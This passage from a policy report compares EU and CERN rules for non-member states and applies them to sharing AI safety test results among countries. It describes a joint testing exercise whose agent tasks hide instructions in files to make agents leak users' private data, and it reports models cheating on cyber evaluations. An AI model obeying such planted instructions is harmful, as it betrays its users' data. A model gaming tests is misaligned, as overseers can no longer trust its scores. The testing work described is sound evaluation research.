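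By contrast, every associated country can join one project on the security, privacy and robustness of AI models and another on using AI for cybersecurity. The Commission seems to worry more about sharing the ability to build AI than about sharing ways to secure it. This is only partly encouraging for an AI safety body, because a list of one model's weaknesses is more sensitive than research on defending models.

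Access can depend on the stage of the work as well as its subject. In Earth observation and satellite communications, associates that pass the assessment can help develop the early components, but the Commission has kept the later preparation of demonstration missions for EU and EEA organisations. An AI safety body could similarly let associates help design a new test but allow only members to run it on an unreleased model.

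The six quantum topics open to Israel are follow-on grants for existing partnerships. The UK and Switzerland are excluded, probably because neither was associated when those partnerships formed. If so, their years outside the programme still limit their access well after their return. A restriction that spares current projects can still shut a country out for a long time if follow-on grants go only to existing partners.

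### Classified information and Galileo

An associate needs a separate security-of-information agreement before its researchers can do classified work at home. The UK signed one in December 2020, alongside its trade agreement. Each side must protect the other's classified documents to an equivalent standard and use them only for the purpose they were supplied for. Only people who need the information for their work may see it, and they also need security clearance for the higher grades. Neither side may pass a document on without the written consent of the side that supplied it, a rule known as originator control.

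The agreement does not oblige either side to share anything. The EU Council normally needs unanimity to conclude one, because the EU treats these agreements as part of its foreign and security policy. Research teams must then show that their staff and premises have clearance before the work begins, and the EU can end a project at any time if the project breaks the security rules.

Switzerland has had a security-of-information agreement since 2008 and Israel since 2009, so all three countries in the 2021 quantum dispute already had one when the Commission tried to exclude them. Such an agreement therefore does not guarantee access to sensitive work. The dispute was mainly about who would control a valuable technology, which an agreement to protect information does not settle.

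The EU is stricter still with Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Alongside its open signal, Galileo has an encrypted one called the Public Regulated Service, which is harder to jam or fake. Only governments and the users they authorise can receive it. Under a 2011 law, a non-EU country needs two agreements before it can use the service, one on security of information and one on the service itself. The UK helped make that law as a member state, but it automatically lost its right to the service when it left the EU. It concluded the first agreement in 2020 but not the second.

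The UK had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, and British companies had built important parts of it, including the satellites' navigation payloads, but this gave the country no claim to the encrypted service. In 2018 the Commission warned that British companies would have to leave the secure parts of the programme. Airbus said it would move work on the ground control system from Portsmouth to France and Germany if it won the next contract, and the EU moved a backup security centre from Hampshire to Spain. The British government announced that its armed forces would not rely on Galileo. It then studied building a rival system and gave up the idea in 2020.

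The loss was foreseeable, because the law was already seven years old when the argument began. British ministers seem to have expected an exception because Britain had helped build the system, but the EU replied that it could not treat an outside country as a member, however close the relationship.

Unreleased models and the details of their weaknesses would probably be an AI safety body's equivalent of the encrypted service. An associate might lend the body its best testers and later be denied the results of tests they had designed. The body would also have less control than the EU has over Galileo, because the EU can change the keys to a satellite signal but the body could not take back a test result it had shared. Security-of-information agreements deal with this by requiring each side to keep protecting the information it received even after the agreement ends. That protection depends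 on the government keeping its promise, which is a reason for a body to be more careful about what it sends an associate than about how it might one day cut the associate off.

### Where Israeli organisations may use EU money

Israel first associated with an EU research programme in 1996 and has taken part in every one since. The main dispute in the first two decades of association concerned the territories Israel occupied in June 1967, which the EU does not recognise as part of Israel.

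In July 2013 the Commission published guidelines for EU funding of Israeli organisations from 2014. To receive a grant, a company or university had to be based within Israel's pre-1967 lines, and it could not spend the money on work in the occupied territories. The rules for loans were stricter and excluded organisations with any operations there. The Israeli government said it would not sign on those terms the agreement on Horizon 2020, which was about to start.

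The two sides compromised that November. The EU kept its guidelines, Israel formally recorded that it did not accept them, and Israeli researchers joined the programme with full rights. The present agreement uses similar wording. It does not apply to areas that came under Israeli administration after 5 June 1967, and states that this does not prejudice Israel's position on them.

This territorial limit applies without a vote by EU governments. The agency that awards the grant checks where the applicant is based and where the work will take place. Tel Aviv University is eligible, for example, but Ariel University, in a West Bank settlement, is not. Applicants can therefore work out whether they are eligible before applying, and a running project is at risk only if its work moves into the territories. Each government could also tell its voters that it had not given way. Other bodies could copy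 the wording if they wanted to associate a country whose borders they did not fully recognise.

### The 2025 proposal to suspend part of Israel's association

Israel's Horizon Europe agreement depends on the Euro-Mediterranean Agreement, a broader treaty with the EU that covers trade and political relations. Article 2 of that treaty makes respect for human rights and democratic principles an essential element. Article 79 lets one side take "appropriate measures" if the other fails to meet its obligations, without further consultation if the matter is especially urgent. Israel can therefore lose part of its research association for breaching the treaty, even if no Israeli researcher has broken a rule.

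On 23 June 2025 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, presented a review that found "indications" that Israel was breaching Article 2. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the partial suspension of the Agreement* (2025), dated 28 July, stated more definitely that Israel was violating human rights and humanitarian law in Gaza. It referred to thousands of civilian deaths and the spread of extreme malnutrition, particularly among children, and condemned the Hamas attacks that began the war.

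The measure would only have barred Israeli companies from new competitions under the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which gives small companies grants and investment. The Commission chose the Accelerator because the technologies it supports are close to the market. In its announcement, the Commission also mentioned the possible military uses of work on cybersecurity, drones and AI. Israeli universities and researchers would have kept their places in joint projects, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes partial suspension of Israel's association to Horizon Europe* (2025).

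Companies that already had Accelerator agreements would have kept them too. The bar would have begun 30 days after the EU notified the Association Council, the joint body that oversees the main treaty. The Commission expected the programme's automatic correction to deal with any effect on Israel's payments.

The Commission chose such a limited measure partly for legal reasons. Article 79 requires each side to give priority to the measures that least disturb the agreement, and the Commission also had to show that its response was proportionate. These rules protect an associate from losing everything at once, but they also weaken the pressure that a suspension can apply. The proposal would have cost Israel access to nearly €200 million in future funding, according to European Jewish Press' *EU member states fail to adopt an EU Commission proposal*. Israeli universities and companies received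 about €1.8 billion between 2014 and 2020 (Eichner, 2026, *‘BDS’s biggest victory ever’*). Losing €200 million was unlikely to change how Israel's government conducted a war, so the proposal was probably meant more to show disapproval than to apply pressure.

The Council of the EU could have adopted the proposal by qualified majority, but the member states' ambassadors discussed it the day after it appeared and failed to agree. Germany and Italy were among the governments that wanted more time. Four or more states with over 35% of the EU's population between them can block a qualified majority, and Germany and Italy together have nearly a third. The Council had still not adopted the proposal in November 2026.

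A separate Commission proposal from September 2025, to suspend the trade part of the main treaty, met similar opposition. Euronews (2026) reported in April that it had stalled, with Germany, Hungary and the Czech Republic among the opponents. Those three countries have only about 23% of the EU's population, so they could not have blocked the proposal alone.

Suspending the whole treaty would need unanimity and would remove the legal basis for Israel's research association. A citizens' initiative, a form of petition that the Commission must answer, has asked for this. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU to review petition to suspend Israel agreement* reports that it had 1,117,104 valid signatures and that the Commission has until 12 May 2027 to reply. The Commission doesn't have to propose anything, and a unanimous vote looks very unlikely while several governments oppose even a partial suspension.

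The member states have protected Israel's formal status, but researchers choose their own partners. Israel's Committee of University Heads reported in June 2026 that attempts to exclude Israel from Horizon Europe had risen by 150%, according to Eichner. Dozens of European universities have promised to end or suspend their ties with Israeli institutions, but Maggiore, Maltepioti and Lázaro (2026), in *Revealed*, found that many of them have nevertheless entered new Horizon Europe projects. A boycott is hard to carry out because a university that wants to avoid Israeli partners may have to leave a large team whose other members want to keep them.

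### What could change in 2028

Israel's agreement covers only Horizon Europe, so Israel will need a new one for the programme that starts in 2028. The EU can keep a country out at that point by not concluding a new agreement, as it did with Switzerland. Under the existing protocol, the Commission and the Israeli authorities settle the terms for each programme, so the Commission could leave Israel out without asking the Council to suspend anything. The states that can now block a suspension would then have much less power to protect Israel. CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia in a similar way in 2024, by letting the agreement expire.

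The rules of the next programme may also make conduct a condition of entry. Eichner reports that a draft would require non-EU participants to respect human rights, international law, gender equality and the Genocide Convention. The current regulation's human rights criterion does not apply to the EU's neighbours, so Israel has never had to meet it. Israeli officials believe the new clause was written with Israel in mind, and Israeli diplomats have been trying to get it amended or removed.

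The European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on the programme on 10 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The Council, which includes the governments that resisted suspension in 2025, must also agree to the final text. If the clause becomes law, its effect will depend largely on who decides whether a country complies. A court ruling would be a clearer trigger than the Commission's own assessment, but it could take years.

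Other members of the Parliament want to exclude Turkey from certain subjects because of its government's conduct. In March 2026 the defence committee voted 29 to five to keep Turkey out of the defence-related parts of the next programme, as Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot MEP proposal to exclude Turkey from defence programme approved* (2026) reports. Costas Mavrides, who proposed the amendment, wants to limit sensitive defence work to countries aligned with the EU's interests and principles. As a candidate for EU membership, Turkey is protected against having parts of the programme left out of its agreement, and the amendment would end that protection for defence. So far this is only the committee's position, but such disputes are likely to become more common as the programme takes on more military research.

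### Which limits an associate can plan around

The limits differ mainly in how much warning they give and how many governments have to agree.

| Limit | Who decides | Running projects | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed competition | Commission, after a qualified-majority vote in committee | Continue, but may lose follow-on grants | Good once the work programme is out, poor before |
| Classified research | Both sides, by agreement; the EU normally needs unanimity | The EU can end projects that break security rules | Good |
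| Galileo's encrypted service | Both sides, by special agreement | British companies had to give up secure work | Good, under the 2011 law |
| Israel's territorial clause | The agency awarding the grant, without a vote | Continue unless work moves to the territories | Good |
| Partial suspension for conduct | Council, by qualified majority | Would have continued under the 2025 proposal | Poor |
| No new agreement after a programme ends | Commission, or Council and Commission, depending on the country | Existing grants normally continue | Poor |

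An associate can plan most easily around the territorial clause and the rules on classified information, because it can check whether it meets the conditions. The Galileo rule was equally clear, and the British government's mistake was to hope for an exception. Closed competitions are less predictable. A government can see the restrictions for the next year or two, but it pays for association over a longer period, and the EU has published no criteria for what counts as strategic or for assessing associates. Christian Ehler's proposal to make the Commission justify exclusions publicly would help if it became law, although the justification would come after the decision.

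A government can't plan for suspension in the ordinary sense, because the trigger is a judgement about its own conduct, but it can estimate the risk. While its agreement lasts, a country is fairly safe if several large member states are friendly to it, but not if few are. A small associate might reasonably regard the voting rule as the most important protection in its agreement. The 2025 proposal also suggests that any first step would be limited and would spare existing grants.

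These protections would be weaker in an AI safety body that copied the EU's rules unchanged. An Israeli company with an Accelerator grant can finish its work after a suspension because it has the money and the contract. An associate partway through a joint test needs continued access to the model, which the developer or its home government could withdraw overnight, however the body's members had voted. The body could at least promise to let associates finish any test on models with downloadable weights, and to keep warning them of serious dangers during a dispute.

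## How does CERN treat states that are not full members?

CERN lets an associated state pay as little as a tenth of a full member's contribution. In return, the state gets a seat on the Council without a vote and a capped share of jobs and contracts. The status has no end date, so CERN's associates avoid the gaps between programmes that shut Switzerland out of Horizon Europe. Universities can get CERN's most valuable product, the data from its experiments, by joining an experiment, even if their country is neither a member nor an associate. An AI safety body could copy much of this, but CERN can share so freely only because nobody owns what it studies and its findings are not dangerous.

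### What members agree to

The current text of CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members have to help scientific information circulate, but no member has to reveal anything if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

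Each member has one vote in the Council. Each sends two delegates, one from its government and one to represent its scientists, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Most decisions need a simple majority, though in practice the Council tries to get close to unanimity. Approving the budget requires a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. A member that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years loses its vote, unless the Council accepts that the member could not avoid falling behind.

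Contributions are based on national income, averaged over three years. The Council can reduce a poorer country's share or cap the largest one. In 2026 the 25 members together pay CHF 1.23 billion, according to CERN. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote.

CERN's member states must take part in at least one basic programme, but they can choose whether to join the others, and they pay for and vote on only those they join. An AI safety body with this rule might need fewer associates, because a cautious government could become a member and join only the work it wanted. States that join CERN later must also make a special payment towards what earlier members have already spent on the facilities. That is fair to the founders, but a young AI body trying to attract more countries would probably do better without this requirement.

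### The grades below membership

For more than fifty years, the Council read the Convention as allowing only European members, according to Voss (2014). Other countries still wanted to take part in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), now CERN's largest machine. In the 1990s some members proposed an associate status. In 1995, however, a committee of the Council decided that cooperation agreements with the United States, Japan, Russia and others would work better, as CERN recorded in a 2002 paper. CERN introduced a status for non-European associates in 2002.

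CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010) records the Council's unanimous decision in June 2010 to open membership to states anywhere in the world and to create the present associate status, which replaced an earlier arrangement. Some associates are on their way to membership and must normally spend two to five years at that stage, while others can remain associates indefinitely.

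| Grade | Minimum contribution | How a state gets it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Full share | All members agree | Germany, Israel |
| Associate on the way to membership | 25% of a full share, then rising | Consensus of the Council | Estonia and Slovenia before they joined |
| Associate | 10% of a full share | Consensus of the Council | Chile, India, Ireland |
| Observer | None fixed | Two thirds of all members | Japan, United States |
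| State with a cooperation agreement | None fixed | Council approves the agreement | Canada, China |

Admitting an associate requires consensus, meaning that no member objects, so any one of the 25 members can block a country. Observer status is easier to obtain, but in 2010 the Council decided to phase it out for states. It survives in a narrower form, tied to a particular project that the state helps pay for. In 2020 the Council made the United States an observer for the planned upgrade of the LHC, and in 2024 it did the same for Japan, according to CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*.

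A state's grade also determines which Council sessions it may attend. The rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) provide for three kinds. Anyone may attend Open sessions, so observer status adds little there. Associates may attend every Restricted session, but observer states may attend only for the items that the Council chooses. Closed sessions are limited to members and a few officials and committee chairs.

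The Council's papers start out as confidential, and after each session the Council labels them Public, Restricted or Confidential. Papers on CERN's relations with particular states are normally Confidential. The resolution that made Cyprus an ordinary associate came out of a Closed session, so a state may not be present when the Council decides its status.

### What an associate pays and receives

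Cyprus ratified its agreement with CERN in July 2026 and printed the English text in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus, *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας μεταξύ της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας και του Ευρωπαϊκού Οργανισμού* (2026). Under the agreement, Cyprus will pay a tenth of what it would owe as a member, with a minimum that the Council set at CHF 1 million in 2019 and raises each year with CERN's costs.

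For a small country, the minimum payment matters more than the percentage. Estonia's full contribution as a member is only CHF 2.1 million, so an associate with an economy of the same size would save about half of that rather than nine tenths. A large country gets a much bigger discount. If India pays the minimum tenth, its full share would be about CHF 189 million, slightly more than the UK's.

| Country | Status | Contribution in 2026 (CHF million) | Vote |
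|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Member | 251.9 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Member | 185.7 | Yes |
| Israel | Member | 28.8 | Yes |
| India | Associate | 18.9 | No |
| Finland | Member | 15.2 | Yes |
| Turkey | Associate | 5.4 | No |
| Estonia | Member | 2.1 | Yes |
| Ireland | Associate | 1.8 | No |
| Lithuania | Associate | 1.0 | No |

India, an associate member, pays more than 11 of the 25 full members do but has no vote. The associates together pay about CHF 44 million, under 4% of what the full members pay, so money can hardly be CERN's main reason for having them. In *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (2017), Tsesmelis, then in charge of CERN's relations with associates and other non-members, gave the official reasons as expertise and capacity building. He said that enlargement was "not an aim in and of itself".

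In return for its contribution, Cyprus can take part in CERN's scientific, training and education programmes. It may speak in the Council and the Finance Committee. When the Finance Committee votes on a recommendation, it must record any opinion Cyprus has expressed and send it to the Council too. Cyprus's position seems a little better than that of the UK's observers on the Horizon Europe committees, who may speak but must leave before the vote.

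Cypriots can apply for fixed-term staff posts, graduate places and student places, but not for permanent jobs. Cypriot companies can bid for CERN's contracts. The agreement caps the combined value of these jobs and contracts at roughly what Cyprus pays in that year. If the total gets close to the cap, CERN can stop Cypriots from applying and Cypriot companies from bidding until the total falls again. CERN cannot cancel existing contracts or withdraw vacancies it has already advertised.

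The cap is simpler than Horizon Europe's automatic correction and protects the associate from an unexpected bill. However, the associate can never receive more money than it contributes, and CERN does not guarantee that the associate's returns will reach the cap. An AI safety body could apply a similar cap to staff posts and research contracts, but not to information, which has no price.

An associate also has duties. Cyprus must grant CERN and its staff the usual legal privileges of an international organisation. A task force will visit about every five years to check that Cyprus still meets the criteria. If Cyprus falls a full year behind with its payments, the Council may suspend its rights, and either side can take a dispute to arbitration. CERN also sets up a joint committee with each new associate to help it settle in. The committee follows the joint scientific work and advises the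 country on what to pursue (Schäfer, 2019, *Joint Liaison Committees Terms of Reference*).

The term on duration is probably the most valuable one for an associate. Cyprus remains an associate until it asks to leave or the Council removes it for no longer meeting the criteria or for seriously breaching its obligations, whereas Horizon Europe association lapses with each programme. The criteria for CERN that Tsesmelis listed in 2017 are also narrower than the EU's. They cover the state of a country's particle physics and industry, its government's support for research, and whether both sides would benefit, but not human rights or foreign policy.

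### Moving between grades

Israel, the only member outside Europe, went from observer to member. It expressed interest in joining in 2008, and in September 2011 the Council admitted it as an associate on the way to membership. The Council approved full membership in December 2013, and Israel joined in January 2014.

The change gave Israel a vote at CERN and a more secure place there than it has in Horizon Europe. CERN can expel a member only if two thirds of all members, now 17 of 25, decide that it has failed to meet its obligations under the Convention. These are mostly to pay, cooperate and respect the staff's independence.

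Cyprus moved the other way, from preparing for full membership to seeking ordinary associate status. It applied for membership in 2009 and became an associate on the way to membership in 2016. A task force that visited in 2022 found that Cyprus was keeping its promises and met most of the criteria, according to CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025). But its physics community was too small and too poorly funded for full membership to benefit both sides. In October 2023 the Council decided that a state in this position could become an ordinary associate, and Cyprus asked to do so in March 2024.

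Without that option, Cyprus would have had to choose between becoming a member before it was ready and leaving altogether. An AI safety body will probably face similar cases, because a government can announce an institute long before it has the staff to test a frontier model. The body could admit such a country as an associate, then offer it membership if a review found that the institute was doing useful work.

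Some associates seek full membership after several years. Lithuania, an associate under a 2017 Council decision, is doing so, and its leaders were due to discuss this with the Council's president, Costas Fountas, in Vilnius in October 2026, as Lrytas' *Lietuvoje lankosi CERN tarybos pirmininkas* (2026) reports. Slovenia, which has a slightly smaller economy, pays CHF 3.4 million as a member, so Lithuania's contribution would probably more than triple. The government seems to think that a vote, permanent posts and a higher limit on contracts are worth the extra cost.

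### Joining an experiment without joining CERN

CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while collaborations of universities and laboratories from many countries run the large experiments. Each collaboration designs, pays for and operates a detector, the instrument that records particle collisions. CERN covers only part of the cost. According to CERN, the institutes, their national funding agencies and CERN sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out what each will contribute in money, equipment or work.

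Researchers whose institute has joined a collaboration can analyse its data wherever they work. At the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, newcomers normally have to do some technical work for the experiment before they are listed as authors on its papers, along with thousands of others. Researchers outside the collaboration have to wait until the data are made public. Under a 2020 policy, the main LHC experiments begin releasing data about five years after the end of the run that produced them.

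A government can give its universities' work with CERN a legal framework by signing a cooperation agreement, without becoming a member or an associate. Many of CERN's visiting researchers, whom it calls users, come from such countries. At the end of 2023 CERN had 12,370 users and listed 7,467 of them under member states (Tsesmelis, 2024). The other 40% or so came from associates and from countries with no formal place in CERN's governing bodies.

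The United States is the most important of these countries. It helped to build the LHC and is an observer, but it has never been a member or an associate. Because the American economy is about six times the size of Germany's, association at a tenth of a full share might cost the US around CHF 150 million a year, more than Italy pays as a member. American researchers would get no data that they cannot already get through the experiments, but the US would gain a permanent seat in Restricted sessions, and its citizens and companies could compete for more of CERN's jobs and contracts. It has evidently preferred to pay for particular projects.

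Chile signed its first cooperation agreement with CERN in 1991, and its universities were already working in ATLAS, CMS and several smaller experiments when the country became an associate member on 2 April 2026 (CERN, 2026). Similarly, Irish scientists had worked at CERN since the 1960s, and Ireland became an associate member in October 2025 (CERN, 2025). Associate membership gave both countries a place in the Council and its committees, access to jobs and training, and the right to bid for contracts.

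For an AI safety body, the equivalent would be a testing collaboration. Several institutes would agree to run a set of tests, and each would contribute staff, computing power or specialist knowledge, such as test questions in a language the others do not speak. Every institute that did its share would receive the full results, even if its government had no status in the body. This would be quicker than association, which took effect for Ireland nearly seven months after the Council's resolution admitting it. It would also deal fairly with countries that want results without contributing.

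The arrangement would work well for models with downloadable weights, because the institutes would not need anyone's permission. For a closed model, the developer would also have to join the memorandum, and would probably insist on approving each participant. A CERN experiment can admit another university without much risk, whereas each new testing institute would make a leak more likely.

### Russia and the Dubna institute

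Russia had been an observer at CERN and had a cooperation agreement with it. In 2013 the Council authorised talks on associate status, but Russia never became an associate. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. It took further measures against Russia and Belarus later that month. In December 2023 it decided to end its cooperation agreements with both countries, and the agreement with Russia expired on 30 November 2024.

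CERN was therefore quick to remove Russia from its meetings but took 33 months to end the scientific work. The agreement was due for renewal, so the Council could end it without showing that Russia had broken its terms. The delay gave the experiments time to find other people to maintain the equipment that Russian institutes had looked after. CERN applied the cut-off to institutes rather than nationalities, so a Russian physicist with a post at a German or American university could carry on. The US export directive of June 2026, by contrast, barred foreigners from two AI models whatever institution they worked for.

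CERN kept its cooperation agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), in Dubna, north of Moscow, after its agreement with Russia had ended. JINR is an intergovernmental organisation with its own member states. CERN and JINR granted each other observer status in September 2014, according to JINR's *Observer Status* (2014). The CERN Council suspended JINR's status in March 2022, and it remains suspended, but scientists from Dubna can still work on CERN's experiments.

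The distinction can be defended legally, because the institute is not an organ of the Russian state and its other members had not invaded another country. It is harder to defend in practice, since Russia hosts the institute and is its main funder, and the agreement gives physicists in Russia a way to keep taking part. An AI safety body that suspended a government would face the same question about any international organisation that government belonged to. This would be easier to settle in advance, for example by limiting what a partner organisation may pass to its members.

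Russia also lost less from the suspension than a country would lose if it were shut out of AI testing. Russian institutes lost their places in the experiments and their early access to data, but CERN still has to publish its results, and physicists in Moscow can read them. A country excluded from an AI safety body would lose access to everything the body did not publish. Because the body would share unpublished information with its participants, it could hardly take 33 months to exclude a government it feared would misuse that information.

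### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

CERN's rule that its results must be made public is the one part of its Convention that an AI safety body clearly cannot adopt as it stands. CERN needs no permission to measure the mass of a particle, and publishing the result harms no one. An evaluator of frontier models studies a company's product, usually under conditions the company has set, and some of its findings could help an attacker.

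CERN's experiments hold back new data for several years, chiefly so that the people who built the detector can analyse it first, and its Council marks some papers Confidential for political or commercial reasons. An AI safety body would need similar labels for its findings, and the period of secrecy would have to depend on the finding. Five years would be far too long for a flaw that the developer had already fixed, but might be too short for a method of making a pathogen.

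CERN's ban on military work would also be difficult to copy. When UK AISI tests whether a model can break into a computer network, the result matters to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Even a body that promised not to work for the military could not guarantee that its findings would have no military use. Governments might then treat the results like intelligence, which they usually share only with close allies.

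Other parts of CERN's model do not depend on openness. An AI safety body could use the sliding contributions, the cap on jobs and contracts, the indefinite status and the regular reviews with little change. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. A similar rule would be even more useful in an AI body, where an associate's government might ask an employee what was in a confidential report.

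In an article that predates the Network, Chatham House, a London think tank, raised several doubts about a CERN-like body for AI safety. The body would probably not control the most capable models, so it would rely on companies for information they prefer to keep private. Even if the companies published their safety findings, there would be a delay, and working behind the frontier might deter good researchers. Testers might also have to copy a model to study it, which could expose it to theft.

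The think tank also argued that AI safety is partly a question of values and social effects, which technical tests cannot settle, and that some risks appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes it harder to found a new international body than it was in the 1950s. Building the computing facilities would also take time and money, although chips and servers are easier to add in stages than the parts of a collider.

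One of these worries has eased since then, because testers do not always need a copy of a model. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic with the company's own tools, so outsiders can examine a model without it leaving the company. The dependence on companies and their governments looks more serious than it did, because in 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI, which had one of the closest working relationships with those developers. An international body would have been at least as exposed to such a request.

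Chatham House also set out the advocates' case. The computer scientist Gary Marcus thinks that a CERN-like body could take safety research beyond what any one company or country can manage. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK's institute, argued that an international laboratory could do the research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. Supporters also expect the body to produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as robustness tests and tools for auditing models. An intergovernmental organisation might be well placed to negotiate access to models on behalf of many countries, and a council with one vote per state would be harder for a single government or company to dominate.

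The argument about shared tools is the best of these, because a body could build most of them without a developer's permission and give them to associates on the same terms as members. However, a developer could train its models on a published test. The argument about voting is weaker, because a council's rules can stop Germany from outvoting Estonia but cannot make the United States release a model. If the countries where developers are based could withhold what the body needed to study, they would have more influence than their single votes suggested.

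Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, have made the fullest recent defence of the idea, but they avoid the problem by pursuing a different goal. They want Europe to have a large public research centre so that it depends less on American technology. Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features: a treaty between governments, independence from industry and from any one country, a council that includes scientists as well as officials, stable long-term funding, a single main site, and staff who take what they learn back home. They complain that the European Commission has borrowed CERN's name for projects that have none of these features.

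A centre that trained its own models would own them, as CERN owns its accelerators, and could decide which associates might study them. That would answer the objection about company secrets, but the centre would need a much larger budget and its models might trail the commercial ones. It would not make the results safe to publish. Hoos and Irgens's six features omit CERN's duty to publish, which explains as well as any of them why a physicist in Chile could use CERN's data long before Chile became an associate.

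## Which test results could be shared with countries outside the body?

An AI safety body could give associated countries its testing standards, its software, and summaries of most results once the model is released. It would probably share transcripts, working attack methods and findings about unreleased models only with a smaller group. Institutes already do roughly this. How much they can share depends on how detailed the information is, who receives it, and whether the developer has released the model.

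### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr wrote her framework as advice to the British and American institutes on what to tell the rest of the Network. An institute first considers whether sharing a piece of information would do any good, by building trust, adding to other institutes' capacity, or bringing governments closer to agreement on the risks. If it would, the institute asks two questions about possible harm:

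- Could the information include anything proprietary or commercially sensitive?
- If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security?

The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, Thurnherr calls the information a "no brainer" and recommends sharing it by default. If either answer is yes, she calls it "high trust" information, which the institute should keep from the Network for now but might share with a trusted ally. If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, the information falls in her "gray area", where the institute decides case by case.

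| Class | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, evaluation standards, risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, results for a model that is already on release |
| Keep back, or share with a trusted ally | Results for a model that is still unreleased, access to that model, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other trade secrets |

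Results from a pre-release test therefore belong in the strictest class until the model launches and in the gray area afterwards, when a leak can tell competitors less. The level of detail also matters. Thurnherr thinks that institutes might share brief reports of cyber incidents, although full ones could show a thief how to steal a model. Even a forecast carries some risk, since a prediction that a model will be good at something dangerous might give a criminal a reason to try to obtain it.

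She presents all this as provisional and expects that splitting the broad categories would settle many of the unclear cases. She also warns that sharing takes staff time, and that institutes that adopt the same methods may all make the same mistakes.

The framework needs some adjustment for associated countries. Thurnherr counts the benefits to the institute that shares. A small country that learned of test results in time to protect its hospitals would gain a great deal, but her framework counts this only if the British or Americans also gain something, such as trust. Her two questions also leave out who receives the information.

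The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), for a series by Network members. The institute's advice depends mainly on who will receive the information. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can have more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them.

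The Canadian institute would let evaluators send jailbreak methods securely to trusted parties, such as the Network's members. It would release sets of questions about weapons or cyberattacks only to carefully vetted recipients with a legitimate need for them. An associated government could qualify, but the body would have to vet it first.

### What the Network's joint tests made public

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial on a single model (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which aimed to improve testing in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*,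 2025). Six other members took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to complete a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the Network's members except the US. The UK led a strand on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

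Singapore led the other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the harmless request. Two other models graded each attempt, and human annotators then judged it themselves, so participants could measure how often the automatic graders were wrong.

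The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents. They found the tasks fairly simple to translate, but translating the tools, which are pieces of code, took more discussion. They agreed to follow each language's usual coding practices as far as possible.

Anyone can read the results of the second and third joint testing exercises, as Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to both reports. In the Singapore-led strand, most of the tasks came from public datasets, and the agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no effects outside the test. Seah and colleagues also refer to the models only as A, B, C and D, with a short description of each.

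A government outside the Network can therefore learn from the report how to test an agent in Hindi, but not which model to avoid. This would make it easy to open the exercises to associated countries, but they would get little warning about particular models. They would gain practice in testing and some influence over what the Network tests. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

The British and American institutes have been more willing to name the models they test. They published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. According to UK AISI, they reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Two governments may agree on a public verdict more easily than ten, although the larger exercises were never meant to produce one.

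### The Network's guidance on automated tests

The guidance the Network completed in July 2026 should be shared by default. It is public, and the Network wrote it for independent evaluators, including those who work with governments and businesses outside the Network.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends grading every model by the same criteria. It allows evaluators to word the questions differently for each model to find out the most it can do, but recommends settling the wording on one set of questions and reporting scores only from another. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model's version, its settings, the company hosting it, and whether its safeguards were on.

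When another institute sends an associated country a score, the country would need the logs to tell whether the model solved the task or found a way round it. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

The guidance covers only tests that software can grade automatically, which the Network expects new evaluators to run first. It leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies, most problems specific to testing agents, and how to interpret results. The Network has therefore not yet agreed on a common method for the tests most likely to lead to an urgent warning.

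### What the UK and Canada share with each other

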